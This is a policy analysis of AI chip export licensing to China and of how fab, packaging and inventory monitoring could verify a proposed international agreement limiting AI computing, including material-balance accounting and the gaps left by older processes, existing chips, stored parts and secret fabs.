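Between December 2025 and May 2026, BIS approved sales of more than 879,000 chips to Chinese companies, according to Goel, in *Trump admin cleared over 879k AI chip sales to Chinese firms*. Some were AMD's MI325X, but suppose for simplicity that they were all H200s. If Nvidia could use its whole stock of 700,000, it would need to make another 179,000. The number of other chips it could have made instead is:

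chips displaced = new H200s × (input per H200 ÷ input per alternative chip)

A CoWoS wafer holds about 29 Hoppers or 14 Blackwells, so the packaging capacity for 179,000 H200s could have gone to about 86,000 Blackwells. An H200 has 141 GB of HBM and a B300 has 288 GB, so the H200s' memory could have supplied about 88,000 B300s. Both figures are about 1.5% of the 5.9 million accelerators that Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2026. If Nvidia had to make all 879,000 H200s from scratch, they would displace 420,000 to 430,000 Blackwells, or about 7% of that total.

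These are upper limits, because new H200s displace other chips only when an input is scarce. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* presents its model as a way to evaluate whether inputs are scarce. The model is useful for estimating the wafers, packaging and memory that H200s require, but its usage data stop at the end of 2025, when HBM was the scarcer input. Later reports of shortages suggest that H200s made in 2026 did displace other chips. Epoch's data can't show whether American users would have received the displaced chips.

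Even Nvidia may not know the full effect. It knows its own orders, but not whether TSMC would have given the same packaging slots to AMD. TSMC would know, but the rule makes the applicant responsible for the certification. The condition on "foundry capacity" may not cover HBM, since memory companies make it. A memory shortage would still count if it delayed one of the applicant's US orders.

The condition also excludes any delay beyond normal lead times. The estimate of displaced chips varies fivefold depending on how much stock was available. Outside data could make a claim of no effect look implausible but couldn't confirm it.

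### Licences compared with shipments

Chipmakers had asked to sell 3.4 million chips to China, about four times as many as BIS approved. Approval doesn't mean a chip was shipped, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the entries are labeled "Approved, not shipped".

*US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reports that deliveries were still negligible in July. China's own import rules were part of the reason. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that a limited number of chips had arrived by August, but that most of each buyer's allowance had to stay outside the mainland.

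Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in sales of licensed Hopper products to China for the quarter that ended on 25 October. In November it said it had stopped shipping them, without explaining why, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*. The $2.4 billion would buy 94,000 H200s at about $25,600 each. But the same article cites a Reuters report that around 600,000 were in Hong Kong, waiting for permission to enter the mainland. If both figures are right, most of the chips in Hong Kong weren't part of that quarter's sales. An estimator who confuses sales, deliveries and approvals could therefore put H200 exports to China anywhere from 94,000 to 879,000.

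The approvals became public only because the House Foreign Affairs Committee used a clause in the export control law that lets it release confidential licensing data if it decides that secrecy is against the national interest. The data corrected at least one number reported in the press. James had understood that each buyer was allowed at most 100,000 chips, but the records show that Tencent was allowed 150,000, as Eastland and Ford report in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*.

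Without such releases, outsiders have to trust official figures or ignore them. The committee released its data about six months after the last approvals. Numbers of chips and buyers aren't enough to test the supply condition, which requires the applicants' data on stocks and orders. The Commerce Department's estimate of Huawei's output is just as hard to check without the evidence behind it.

In November, the Commerce Department still described the January policy as the basis for H200 licensing. The same week, it announced tighter controls on chips for overseas data centres that Chinese companies use.

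### What allied governments could add

An export licence application normally names the goods, the quantity, the buyer and the intended user. Files held by American allies could therefore fill some of the gaps in public trade data:

| Government | Relevant exports | What a licence file could add |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | ASML's scanners | The customer and perhaps the fab |
| Japan | Tokyo Electron's tracks and other chipmaking tools | The customer and perhaps the fab |
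| Taiwan | TSMC's dies and finished packages | The buyer and the stated use |
| South Korea | HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix | The buyer and the type of memory |

These files cover only goods that need a licence. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, Japan put immersion scanners on its control list for all destinations in July 2023, and the Netherlands did so in September 2024. Licence files may therefore omit many of the scanners that Chinese fabs bought earlier and still use. As with the H200, governments would also need customs or delivery records to know whether a licensed machine was shipped.

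Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control group whose members notify one another of certain licence refusals, but these notices don't show how many scanners or memory stacks a government allowed to be exported. Taiwan isn't a member, but the United States can get some Taiwanese data directly because its foundry rule applies to TSMC.

### Objections about cost and trade secrets

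The CSIS article, co-written by former TSMC lawyer Fang-Wei Lin, argues that the foundry rule places the heaviest burden on fabs and covers more chips than the industry expected. A harmless 14 nm chip could become impossible to export if no trusted company can vouch for its performance.

BIS expected the new requests and reports to add 1,704 submissions and 385 hours of work a year, or less than 14 minutes each. That seems too low for the vetting form alone, since a foundry may have to search corporate records to answer some of its questions. However, BIS says companies had asked for more detailed guidance, and a transistor limit is at least clearer than a general duty to be suspicious.

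Trade secrets are a harder problem. To test the H200 condition properly, officials would need to know how much capacity TSMC has for each process and which customers are waiting for it. TSMC considered its capacity by process too sensitive to disclose even in a confidential industry survey, and customers might object to a foundry disclosing their orders.

### Front companies and limited staff

A foundry knows how many dies a customer orders, but not where they end up. Sophgo, whose order matched the TSMC die in Huawei's 910B, couldn't become an approved or authorised designer under the 2025 rule because it is Chinese. But a front company with a plausible website and no visible Chinese owner could still answer every question on the vetting form acceptably.

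Better searches of ownership records would catch some of these companies. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar (2026) recommends such searches for screening buyers but notes that they can't show what happens after a sale. Tang and Tran add that buyers in China can redirect chips after import, and that American officials have little power to investigate there.

BIS also has limited capacity to check what companies tell it. Avellar says its budget is relatively small and its technology outdated, and argues that even the $450 million requested for fiscal 2027 wouldn't fully fix these problems. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said BIS head Jeffrey Kessler pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster. If he did, staff probably had less time to check the supply certifications.

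Avellar suggests that accredited private auditors could do some of the checking, though the United States has no accreditation system for them yet. An auditor could examine confidential orders and inventory, then report only whether they support the certification. The auditor would need TSMC's records as well as Nvidia's to judge whether exports had displaced chips for American users.

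## Using fab monitoring to verify an international agreement

An agreement to limit AI computing would be harder to check than an export licence, because rival governments would have to trust figures about each other's factories. No such agreement exists, but researchers have proposed several, and most rely on tracking chips from production onward.

A verifier would have to establish that:

- declared fabs make only what they declare;
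- every new accelerator enters a register;
- nobody makes accelerators anywhere else.

Inspectors can check declared fabs and the register by counting, but to rule out undeclared production they have to search for it. Counts at declared sites help with this only indirectly, for example by showing that no dies or memory have gone missing.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides enforcement into three problems: stopping the misuse of monitored chips, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding hidden ones. Fab monitoring addresses the second problem. If it worked perfectly, inspectors would need to search for hidden chips only when the agreement began, because nobody could add to the hidden stock later. If some new chips escaped monitoring, inspectors would have to keep searching.

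### The inspection procedure

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full treaty text written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of AI that far exceeds human abilities. The draft leaves the methods of monitoring fabs to a later annex, so the steps below combine it with other proposals.

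The procedure starts with declarations. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes an international registry to which fabs and their suppliers would report production volumes, technical specifications and sales. Scher and colleagues' draft also requires a register of every group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s. Countries would have 120 days to list each group's location, chip types, quantities and serial numbers, and would then update the list at least every 90 days.

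The next step is a baseline inventory. Krawec (2026) explains in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) requires states to itemise the nuclear material at a facility by type, quantity, location and form. A chipmaker's inventory would have to list unfinished wafers, loose dies, HBM stacks, finished packages and scrap. Unfinished wafers alone would be a large entry. If each wafer takes 12 weeks, a company that completes 576,000 in a 13-week quarter has about 530,000 in production at any time. Stored dies matter even more because they are ready to package. An inventory that left out Huawei's 2.9 million TSMC dies would have missed enough to make up to 1.45 million Ascend 910Cs.

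Inspectors would then need a continuing presence. Wasil and colleagues suggest inspectors could use a fab's floor area or its number of lithography machines to estimate the maximum number of chips it could make. Outsiders already make such estimates, with wide margins of error, but inspectors could ask for the machines' logs and replace guesses about exposures per wafer with records. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* describes a hypothetical system that adds instruments inside the production line and regular accounting of chipmaking machines. The system would also monitor the suppliers of those machines, possibly with cameras.

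Inspectors would mainly count wafers and dies. They would record the wafers that enter and leave the fab, which product is on each one, and how many dies pass and fail. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes that auditors compare the registry with fab output logs, customs documents and cloud companies' purchase records.

Packaging combines the dies and memory into an accelerator that can carry its own serial number. Inspectors would enter each accelerator in the register, count the failed packages, and check that the plant had used the right number of dies and HBM stacks.

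The last step is chain of custody, a record of who holds each accelerator until a declared data centre installs it. Scher and colleagues' draft requires 14 days' notice and approval for every transfer, and lets inspectors watch. For a transfer between countries, the sender and receiver would have to agree on the route and confirm receipt. Broken chips would count as working ones until inspectors certified their destruction. Shippers could also use tamper-evident seals with unique numbers, like those the IAEA already puts on nuclear material.

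### How the proposals differ

The main proposals disagree less about whether to monitor production than about how much of the agreement should depend on it.

| Proposal | Role of production monitoring | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Wasil and colleagues | Inspectors estimate a fab's maximum output and sample its chips | A maximum isn't a count |
| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | Inspectors locate chips once, then keep them under watch | It needs a secure supply chain |
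| Harack and colleagues | It supports checks on what data centres compute | Undeclared chips escape those checks |
| Scher and colleagues | All AI chip production is tracked, or it stops | The methods are left to an annex |
| Koopmanschap and Barten | They compare other proposals | They assess only technical feasibility |

Wasil and colleagues list fab inspections as one of ten verification methods. They would also have inspectors sample chips midway through production to check for any security features that an agreement required. Sampling works well for checking a design rule that applies to every chip, but it would be a poor way to detect that a few thousand chips were missing.

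*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues for tracking chips instead of hunting for secret data centres, mainly because companies may learn to spread one training run across many sites, so a violator wouldn't need a large, visible building. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, assume that distributed training will work with little loss of efficiency, but they focus on verifying what known chips are doing. They think a few years of serious work could make rules about data-centre computation verifiable. If they are right about distributed training, an accurate production count is more valuable, because a violator could use missing chips even in small, scattered groups.

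Scher and colleagues' Article VI has the strictest rules on production. Monitoring would begin where companies make HBM and logic dies, then continue through testing, packaging and assembly. If inspectors couldn't track a factory's production, the factory would have to stop making AI chips until they could. The article also allows annual limits on output and a presumption against selling countries outside the agreement AI chips or the machines that make them.

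Of the eight proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compared, six include tracking chip production, but only three include fab inspections. Scher and colleagues' draft isn't one of the three, presumably because of the missing annex. At least three proposals therefore depend on a production count without specifying who would enter the fab to make it.

### Does a concentrated supply chain make monitoring easy?

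These proposals share the premise that chip production is easy to monitor because so few companies are capable of it. MIRI's *Summary* of the *Mechanisms* report describes the chip supply chain as highly bottlenecked and easier to secure than data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that tracking every new chip would be technically sufficient today, because there are so few advanced fabs, packaging plants, HBM makers and suppliers of EUV machines.

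Inspectors would know where to go because AI chip production is concentrated in a few plants. Scher and colleagues think only two or three plants can run the TSMC process used to make most AI chips, while the IAEA monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities.

Even with few sites, counting the AI chips they produce isn't easy. The four largest US designers used only about a tenth of TSMC's advanced wafers in 2025, so inspectors would also have to confirm that the other nine-tenths weren't for AI. Scher and colleagues say that AI chips are easy to recognise by their large HBM capacity and specialised circuits for multiplying matrices. However, the HBM isn't added until packaging, and finding the circuits on a wafer requires a microscope or the design file. Inspectors could use die size to quickly tell an 800 mm² Blackwell die from a phone processor, but not to tell every AI chip from every large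 server or networking chip.

Fab monitoring would be hardest in China. SMIC makes Huawei's Ascend dies with immersion scanners, which are far more common than EUV machines, and Huawei hasn't identified who makes the memory in its latest chip. The world's AI chip production is still highly concentrated, since Epoch projects that Huawei's computing power in 2026 will be less than 4% of Nvidia's. But an American verifier would probably worry most about Huawei's output.

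The bottlenecks may also ease. Some of TSMC's customers are already turning to other packaging companies. Scher and colleagues warn that monitoring gets harder the longer governments wait.

Koopmanschap and Barten propose halting production as a fallback. A halt would be easy to verify if the whole fab closed, but if it kept making phone and computer chips, inspectors would have to check that no AI chips were among them. The premise is a good reason to start with production, but it gives little indication of how accurate the count would be.

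### Material balance

Nuclear inspectors test a count with a material balance:

missing material = opening stock + inputs − outputs − closing stock

The material balance is zero if every figure is right and nobody has diverted anything. Outputs must include waste, or ordinary losses will look like diversion. Krawec describes how the IAEA uses this calculation to compare a state's declarations with what inspectors measure.

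TSMC's revenue implies that it made about 576,000 wafers on its 5 nm-class processes in the fourth quarter of 2025. If one percent of those wafers (5,760) held only B200 dies, they would supply about 92,000 finished accelerators, at about 16 per wafer. The 90% interval for accelerators per wafer gives a range of 63,000 to 107,000.

That would be a serious violation. Scher and colleagues' draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, which they calculate would take 16 H100s about two years. At the same speed per chip and the same efficiency, 92,000 B200s could reach that limit in about three hours. Training across that many chips would be less efficient, but a B200 is also much faster than an H100. A single wafer could supply enough B200s to exceed the draft's stricter limit on unregistered groups of chips.

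Open-source estimates can't verify compliance at this level. At Epoch's price of $17,500 per wafer, an error of $175 changes the wafer count by 1%. Epoch's price range for 3 nm wafers is wide enough to change that count by more than 25%. A verifier with only TSMC's published accounts couldn't tell a quarter with 5,760 missing wafers from one with none.

Inspectors inside the fab could do far better than outside observers, because they can count the wafers. But the fab could still hide chips by understating its die yield, the share of dies that work. Suppose it makes 60,000 Blackwell wafers in a quarter and declares a yield of 60% when the true yield is 62%. With 65 dies per wafer, it could account for every wafer and still hide 78,000 good dies, enough for 39,000 packages before packaging losses. To prevent this, inspectors would have to keep control of the dies declared as failed, retest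 some of them and watch their destruction.

Counting at packaging reduces the problem. The four designers used about 168,000 CoWoS wafers in the fourth quarter of 2025. At 14 Blackwells per wafer, 1% of those wafers would hold about 24,000 packages before any failures. On the same basis, 1% of the 5 nm-class wafers would supply 112,000 packages. Inspectors can also check the number of dies used in packaging against the number of HBM stacks. The table shows hypothetical figures for one quarter at a plant that makes accelerators with two dies and eight HBM stacks each.

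| | Logic dies | HBM stacks |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 400,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Received | 2,400,000 | 9,600,000 |
| Used in 1,000,000 working packages | 2,000,000 | 8,000,000 |
| Used in 100,000 failed packages | 200,000 | 800,000 |
| Expected closing stock | 600,000 | 2,800,000 |
| Counted closing stock | 590,000 | 2,760,000 |
| Missing | 10,000 | 40,000 |

The missing dies would supply 5,000 accelerators, and so would the missing stacks. This match suggests that someone assembled 5,000 packages without declaring them. If only dies were missing, a secret die bank or a counting mistake would be more likely.

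Inspectors would also have to decide how large a gap justifies an accusation. If the errors in the entries are independent, the standard deviation of the total is:

σ = √(σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σₙ²)

Assuming normally distributed errors, inspectors can catch 95% of diversions with a 5% false alarm rate only if the missing quantity is at least 3.3σ. If every entry in the dies column had an error of 0.1%, σ would be about 3,200 dies. Inspectors could then reliably detect a loss of about 10,600 dies, or 5,300 packages, so the 5,000 packages in the example would be just below the detection limit. With errors of 0.01%, they could detect a loss of about 530 packages.

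Serial numbers should make honest counting errors rare, so false records are the bigger danger. The formula does not protect against a plant that reports working packages as failures, or against dies that never reach a declared packaging plant. Inspectors therefore need to check that the dies leaving the fab match those arriving for packaging, and that each site's own accounts balance.

### Where the nuclear comparison holds

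The IAEA has shown that inspectors can account for nuclear material across many countries and several stages of production. Scher and colleagues cite its network of more than 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals. An AI chip agreement could use much of the same equipment. Chips would be easier to account for in one respect, because inspectors can count dies one by one, whereas some nuclear material is powder, gas or liquid.

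The IAEA compares what states declare, what its inspectors find and what other sources report. Estimates based on satellite images, revenue and packaging could provide that outside evidence for chips. They would be too rough to find a missing 1%, but could expose a declaration that was wrong by half.

Missile treaties offer another precedent. Under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union could monitor each other's former missile factories for 13 years. Inspectors watched the gates and could weigh or X-ray vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile, but they couldn't enter the factories.

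Gate checks would work much less well for chips than for missiles. A person could carry a die out in a pocket, whereas moving a missile takes a large truck. Chips also don't emit radiation that would reveal them, and inspectors can't tell what a chip does by looking at it. They would have to search people and parcels, or rely on counts inside the building.

The IAEA draws its conclusions about a state roughly once a year, which would be too slow for a chip agreement. Epoch estimates that an accelerator goes on sale about ten weeks after the fab completes its wafer, so an annual balance could come long after missing chips had been put to use. A chip agreement would need balances at least every quarter, and preferably every month.

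Better software would also make past errors in counting chips more serious. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train an AI system of given ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, 5,000 missing accelerators could, after two years, train a system that would have needed 45,000 at the start. This is partly why the draft agreement also restricts AI research. But they say AI chips typically last only a few years, so a hidden stock would eventually wear out or become obsolete.

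The largest obstacle may be that no international body has the power to demand inventory reports from fabs. Krawec rates an AI version of the IAEA's inventory reports as having low feasibility for the same reason, though that rating is for hardware in data centres.

### Objections and replies

The strongest practical objection is trade secrecy. Inspectors who verified die yields would learn some of the industry's most valuable data. Governments might also object, since the same fabs may make chips for military use. Harack and colleagues call the conflict between transparency and security the central political challenge for some AI agreements.

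*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) suggests using neutral third-party verifiers and sharing data in ways that protect privacy. Like a private auditor checking an export licence, a neutral body could tell governments whether the accounts balanced without passing on the underlying data. This seems workable for packaging, where inspectors need counts of parts but not the details of the process. It is less convincing for the fab, because someone still has to check why dies failed. The paper also deals mainly with whether chips have been tampered with, and it concludes that no single technique gives enough protection even against that.

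Taiwan's status creates a different problem, since TSMC makes most of the world's AI chips there but Taiwan couldn't easily sign a treaty alongside China. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan isn't a party to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but says it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits IAEA inspectors under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States. Scher and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for chips.

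The precedent shows that a legal solution is possible, but Taiwan might not accept this one, because the draft is designed to support China's independent efforts to verify compliance. China might not trust inspectors chosen by Taiwan and the United States, and Taiwan might refuse to let Chinese officials into TSMC's fabs. Inspectors from other countries could help if China accepted their counts.

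The burdens would also be unequal, because Taiwan and South Korea would host much of the inspection while American companies buy most of the chips. Countries would probably disagree about production limits too. If each country's limit matched its current share, China would remain far behind, but equal limits would remove much of the American side's advantage. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would give up the US lead in AI.

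The draft's rules on chipmaking machines could be even more contentious. Every transfer would need consensus on an executive council whose first members would be the United States and China. As written, China could therefore block the transfer of a Dutch lithography scanner to TSMC, and the United States could block one to SMIC. In return, members could keep making and buying AI chips under monitoring. This would be a real benefit to a country that export controls now shut out, but would offer little to the United States, which can already get the chips.

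Finally, a country could comply for years and then withdraw with its fabs intact. Scher and colleagues would limit this risk by capping annual chip production and regulating chipmaking machines more strictly than chips, because a new fab can add to a country's supply for many years. They also consider shutting down the whole supply chain, which a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild, but they prefer to keep the benefits of existing AI.

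Monitoring can't prevent a country from withdrawing, but other countries would know roughly how much computing power it had and how quickly it could make more. For example, if China withdrew while Huawei was producing chips at its projected 2026 rate, it could add about 880,000 H100e a year. Other governments could at least plan for an open withdrawal, which they couldn't do for chips they didn't know about.

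### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China have started talking about AI, but there is no public sign that they have discussed monitoring chip production. In September 2026 they agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Its purpose is to exchange views on risks and benefits, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. The Chinese foreign ministry's account, in Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, also describes a dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents.

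The agenda had grown slightly by November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to share best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions. The agreement didn't appear in any written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

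Bessent discussed chips as an export issue. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports him saying that the United States would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China.

Scher and colleagues imagine reaching their full agreement in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures, and an incident channel could be one of these. But Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the limited results of the September summit may be close to the most that current relations allow, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. In the same article, technology policy analyst Paul Triolo says both governments would first need domestic rules requiring AI companies to report serious incidents. Production declarations would need similar rules for chipmakers, since the reports the United States now collects from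 foundries are incomplete.

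## Production that fab monitoring can miss

Even if every advanced fab accepted inspectors, a country could still get computing power from older processes, chips made before the agreement, stored parts, a secret fab, or chips sold for another purpose. Chips that already exist are probably the largest gap, and secret fabs the smallest for now.

### Older processes

An agreement might cover only the most advanced fabs, because they make the best AI chips. A violator could then use an older process, though it would need more wafers and electricity. The table shows estimates of how many wafers it would take to match 100,000 H100s. The estimates use die yields of 60% for Nvidia's chips (an assumption), 35% for the Ascend 910C and 53% for the Ascend 950. They leave out packaging losses.

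| Process class | Chip | H100e per chip | Working chips per wafer | H100e per wafer | Wafers for 100,000 H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 nm | Nvidia H100 | 1.00 | 39 | 39 | 2,600 |
| 7 nm | Huawei Ascend 950 | 0.51 | 38 | 19 | 5,200 |
| 7 nm | Nvidia A100 | 0.32 | 37 | 12 | 8,500 |
| 7 nm | Huawei Ascend 910C | 0.81 | 14 | 11 | 8,800 |
| 14 nm | Nvidia V100 | 0.13 | 38 | 4.8 | 21,000 |

The V100, from 2017, uses a TSMC process roughly comparable to 14 nm. Nvidia rates it at 125 trillion 16-bit operations per second, about an eighth of an H100. A modern 14 nm design might do better. The 910C can do about 1.6 times as many operations per mm² as the A100, though both are 7 nm-class chips. The same improvement at 14 nm would cut the requirement to about 13,000 wafers.

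These ratings can also overstate a chip's performance. The Council on Foreign Relations cites DeepSeek researchers who found that the 910C performs 60% as well as an H100, rather than the 81% its rating suggests. At 60%, matching 100,000 H100s would take about 12,000 wafers of 910Cs.

The extra electricity that V100s need is a bigger penalty than the extra silicon. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100s need about 10 MW, so 100,000 need about 100 MW. A V100 uses 300 W, compared with 700 W for an H100, but it takes eight V100s to match one H100. If the rest of the data centre's power use scales with that of the chips, matching 100,000 H100s with V100s would take about 340 MW. At 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, the extra 240 MW would cost roughly $150 million a year.

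The 14 nm wafers would cost about $80 million at an assumed $4,000 each, compared with $45 million for the 4 nm wafers. Packaging and servers for 800,000 V100s would probably cost much more than the wafers. But 100,000 H100s would cost $2.5 billion at $25,000 each, so a government that couldn't buy them might well accept the expense.

Making 21,000 wafers over a year takes about 1,700 a month, or 0.4% of SMIC's total capacity. No outside estimate of SMIC's output is precise enough to reveal production this small. The memory would be harder to hide. Each V100 has four HBM stacks, so the whole set would need about 3.2 million stacks, a quarter of what Patel and colleagues think China had imported in total. A monitoring system that did not cover 14 nm fabs could still detect this violation through HBM, packaging or electricity.

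Wei Shaojun, vice-president of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, has proposed a chip that could do without HBM or a CoWoS-style interposer, so tracking the supply of either would not reveal its production. The design would stack 14 nm logic dies directly on 18 nm memory. Hybrid bonding would join the two with very short, dense connections, so the chip would spend less time and energy moving data. According to TrendForce, Wei says the design relies on a "fully home-grown supply chain" and could approach the performance of Nvidia's 4 nm chips.

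Tom's Hardware objects that there is no evidence that such a chip exists or that China could build it. Stacking could bring a 14 nm chip much closer to an H100 when memory is the bottleneck, as it often is when a model generates text, but it doesn't add arithmetic units to the logic die. Geopolitechs reports that Wei also discussed a supercomputer capable of 10²¹ operations per second. If he meant 16-bit operations, that would take about 8 million V100-class dies, or 210,000 wafers. A project that size would be much harder to hide than one equivalent to 100,000 H100s.

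### Chips that already exist

Fab inspections can't find chips that have already been sold. Epoch AI counts roughly 20 million H100-equivalents (H100e) sold by the end of 2025, more than half of them in that year. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) considers tracking new production much easier than tracking chips already sold. He also warns that governments expecting an agreement might stockpile chips first, or refuse to let inspectors count the chips in military data centres.

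Sales records would account for most of the stock. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch's data link 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. (They call the units chips, but the total matches Epoch's count in H100-equivalents.) Of the remaining 4.5 million, Epoch attributes 1.12 million to China and the rest to other owners, some of them unknown. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving around a million untraced, or 5% of the total.

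Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* gives a more optimistic estimate from the AI Futures Project, that governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. The remaining 1.5% would have been 300,000 H100e at the end of 2025. Epoch AI finds that the number of chips publicly alleged to have been diverted or gone missing had already almost reached that level, and is almost certain that the true amount smuggled into China is higher. Reaching 98.5% would therefore require governments to find a good share of the smuggled chips too.

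How long would a hidden 5% matter? Suppose monitoring had begun at the end of 2025, with 1 million H100e hidden. For illustration, assume that:

- the world's 20 million H100e were made up of 1 million sold in 2022, 2.5 million in 2023, 5.5 million in 2024 and 11 million in 2025;
- the hidden chips have the same mix of ages;
- every chip retires five years after the year of its sale;
- legal production is 30 million H100e in 2026 and grows by 50% a year.

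The last column shows how much computing power the same training would have needed in 2025, assuming better software cuts the requirement to a third each year.

| End of | Hidden stock (million H100e) | Share of world stock | Equivalent in 2025 (million H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1.00 | 5% | 1.0 |
| 2026 | 1.00 | 2.0% | 3.0 |
| 2027 | 0.95 | 1.0% | 8.6 |
| 2028 | 0.83 | 0.5% | 22 |
| 2029 | 0.55 | 0.2% | 45 |
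| 2030 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

The hidden chips stop mattering within two or three years if the aim is to stop one country from overtaking another, because legal production far exceeds them. But they become more useful every year until they wear out, which matters if the aim is to stop anyone from training a dangerous model. The threefold figure is the lowest in the range Barnett cites, which goes up to sixtyfold. Restrictions on AI research could slow the increase in the chips' usefulness, but a halt in chip production would keep the hidden share at 5% for as long as the chips lasted.

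The five-year lifespan is uncertain. Epoch puts the typical lifespan at three to six years, and IFP notes that earlier chip generations were used to train leading models for roughly four years. A violator who couldn't buy replacements would probably keep its chips running longer than a normal owner would. Delay also makes the problem worse. Under the same assumptions, 5% of the stock at the end of 2026 would be 2.5 million H100e.

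A million H100e would need about 1,000 MW, so their owner would probably spread them across many sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a satellite-image classifier that found every data centre above 10 MW but missed all four smaller ones in the sample. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that a state could probably hide clusters of 5,000 chips, with each cluster using about as much power as 5,500 American homes. Hiding a million H100s this way would take 200 clusters. If each cluster had an independent 1% chance of exposure in a year, inspectors would have an 87% chance of learning of at least one that year. Discovering one would reveal the violation but not the other 199 sites.

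### Stored dies, wafers and memory

A country that stockpiles parts can assemble chips long after a fab made those parts. Governments could use satellite images and electricity data to see that a fab had closed, while a packaging plant elsewhere kept producing accelerators. Huawei, for example, kept making Ascend chips from stockpiled dies after TSMC had stopped shipping them.

Logic dies take up very little space. The 2,600 wafers needed for 100,000 H100s would fit in about 100 standard 25-wafer boxes. A satellite couldn't find these boxes, and an inspector would have to know which room to search.

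HBM and packaging take more effort. A violator could store HBM stacks as well, but would need somewhere to join them to the dies. Packaging 100,000 Hoppers over a year, at 29 per CoWoS wafer, would take about 290 wafers a month, or 0.4% of TSMC's CoWoS capacity at the end of 2025. A secret packaging line could therefore be small, though it would need specialised machines and staff.

A baseline inventory would limit the problem if inspectors checked it against past production, because counting only the parts a company declares can't reveal any it has hidden. Inspectors would have to compare the wafers a fab made in previous years with the chips that customers received, the dies that failed and the dies still in storage.

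Small errors in old production records could hide many accelerators. TSMC made roughly 3.8 million 3 nm and 5 nm-class wafers in 2025. If the records omitted 1% of them, and all the omitted wafers held H100 dies, those wafers would supply about 1.5 million accelerators before packaging losses. If inspectors knew which design was on each wafer, they could check only the roughly 380,000 wafers used by the four largest US designers, and a 1% error could hide about 150,000 accelerators. Governments could make these checks easier by preserving fab and test records before they agree on anything else.

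After the baseline, inspectors could seal the declared stock or limit how many weeks of dies a company may hold. Either measure would also reduce how quickly a country could make accelerators if it left the agreement.

### Secret fabs

Koopmanschap and Barten say that no one can make frontier AI chips in a covert fab today because such a fab would be too large and complex to build in secret. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also says a covert supply chain would be very difficult to set up and suggests that international rules and whistleblower programmes may be enough to detect one.

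Size alone is a weak reason to be confident that monitoring would catch a fab. Making 100,000 H100e a year would take about 430 wafers a month with Ascend 950s, or 730 with 910Cs. A single immersion scanner could expose several times that many. The cleanroom might need less than 1,500 m², based on the rough ratios used for satellite images. The fab would cost $70 million to $120 million at SMIC's average spending per wafer of added monthly capacity. A real fab would be larger and more expensive, because it needs at least one of every type of machine however few wafers it makes. But a government could afford it, and the building wouldn't have to stand out.

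The violator could also make weaker chips and use more of them, so its inability to copy Nvidia's latest accelerator wouldn't rule out a secret fab.

Running a secret fab would be harder than hiding the building. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Introduction to AI chip making in China* notes that fabs need engineers and technicians whose knowledge takes years of experience to gain. A country with its own chip industry could move people from declared fabs, but their absence might be noticed. The fab would also need light-sensitive film, gases, spare parts and servicing, much of which China still imports. Huawei-linked companies have had trouble reaching mass production even without hiding their fabs.

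A secret logic fab would also need a secret source of memory. It would take about 123,000 910Cs to equal 100,000 H100s, and those 910Cs would contain almost a million HBM stacks. Phone memory might replace some of the HBM, as it may in the 950PR, but text generation would be slower.

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests controlling chipmaking machines and materials, including blank wafers. Controls on machines seem more promising because a missing scanner is much easier to notice than missing wafers. The 730 wafers for a secret fab would be less than 0.01% of the about 10 million 300 mm wafers that the world's fabs can process in a month. However, a violator could claim to have scrapped a scanner or use one that it bought before the agreement.

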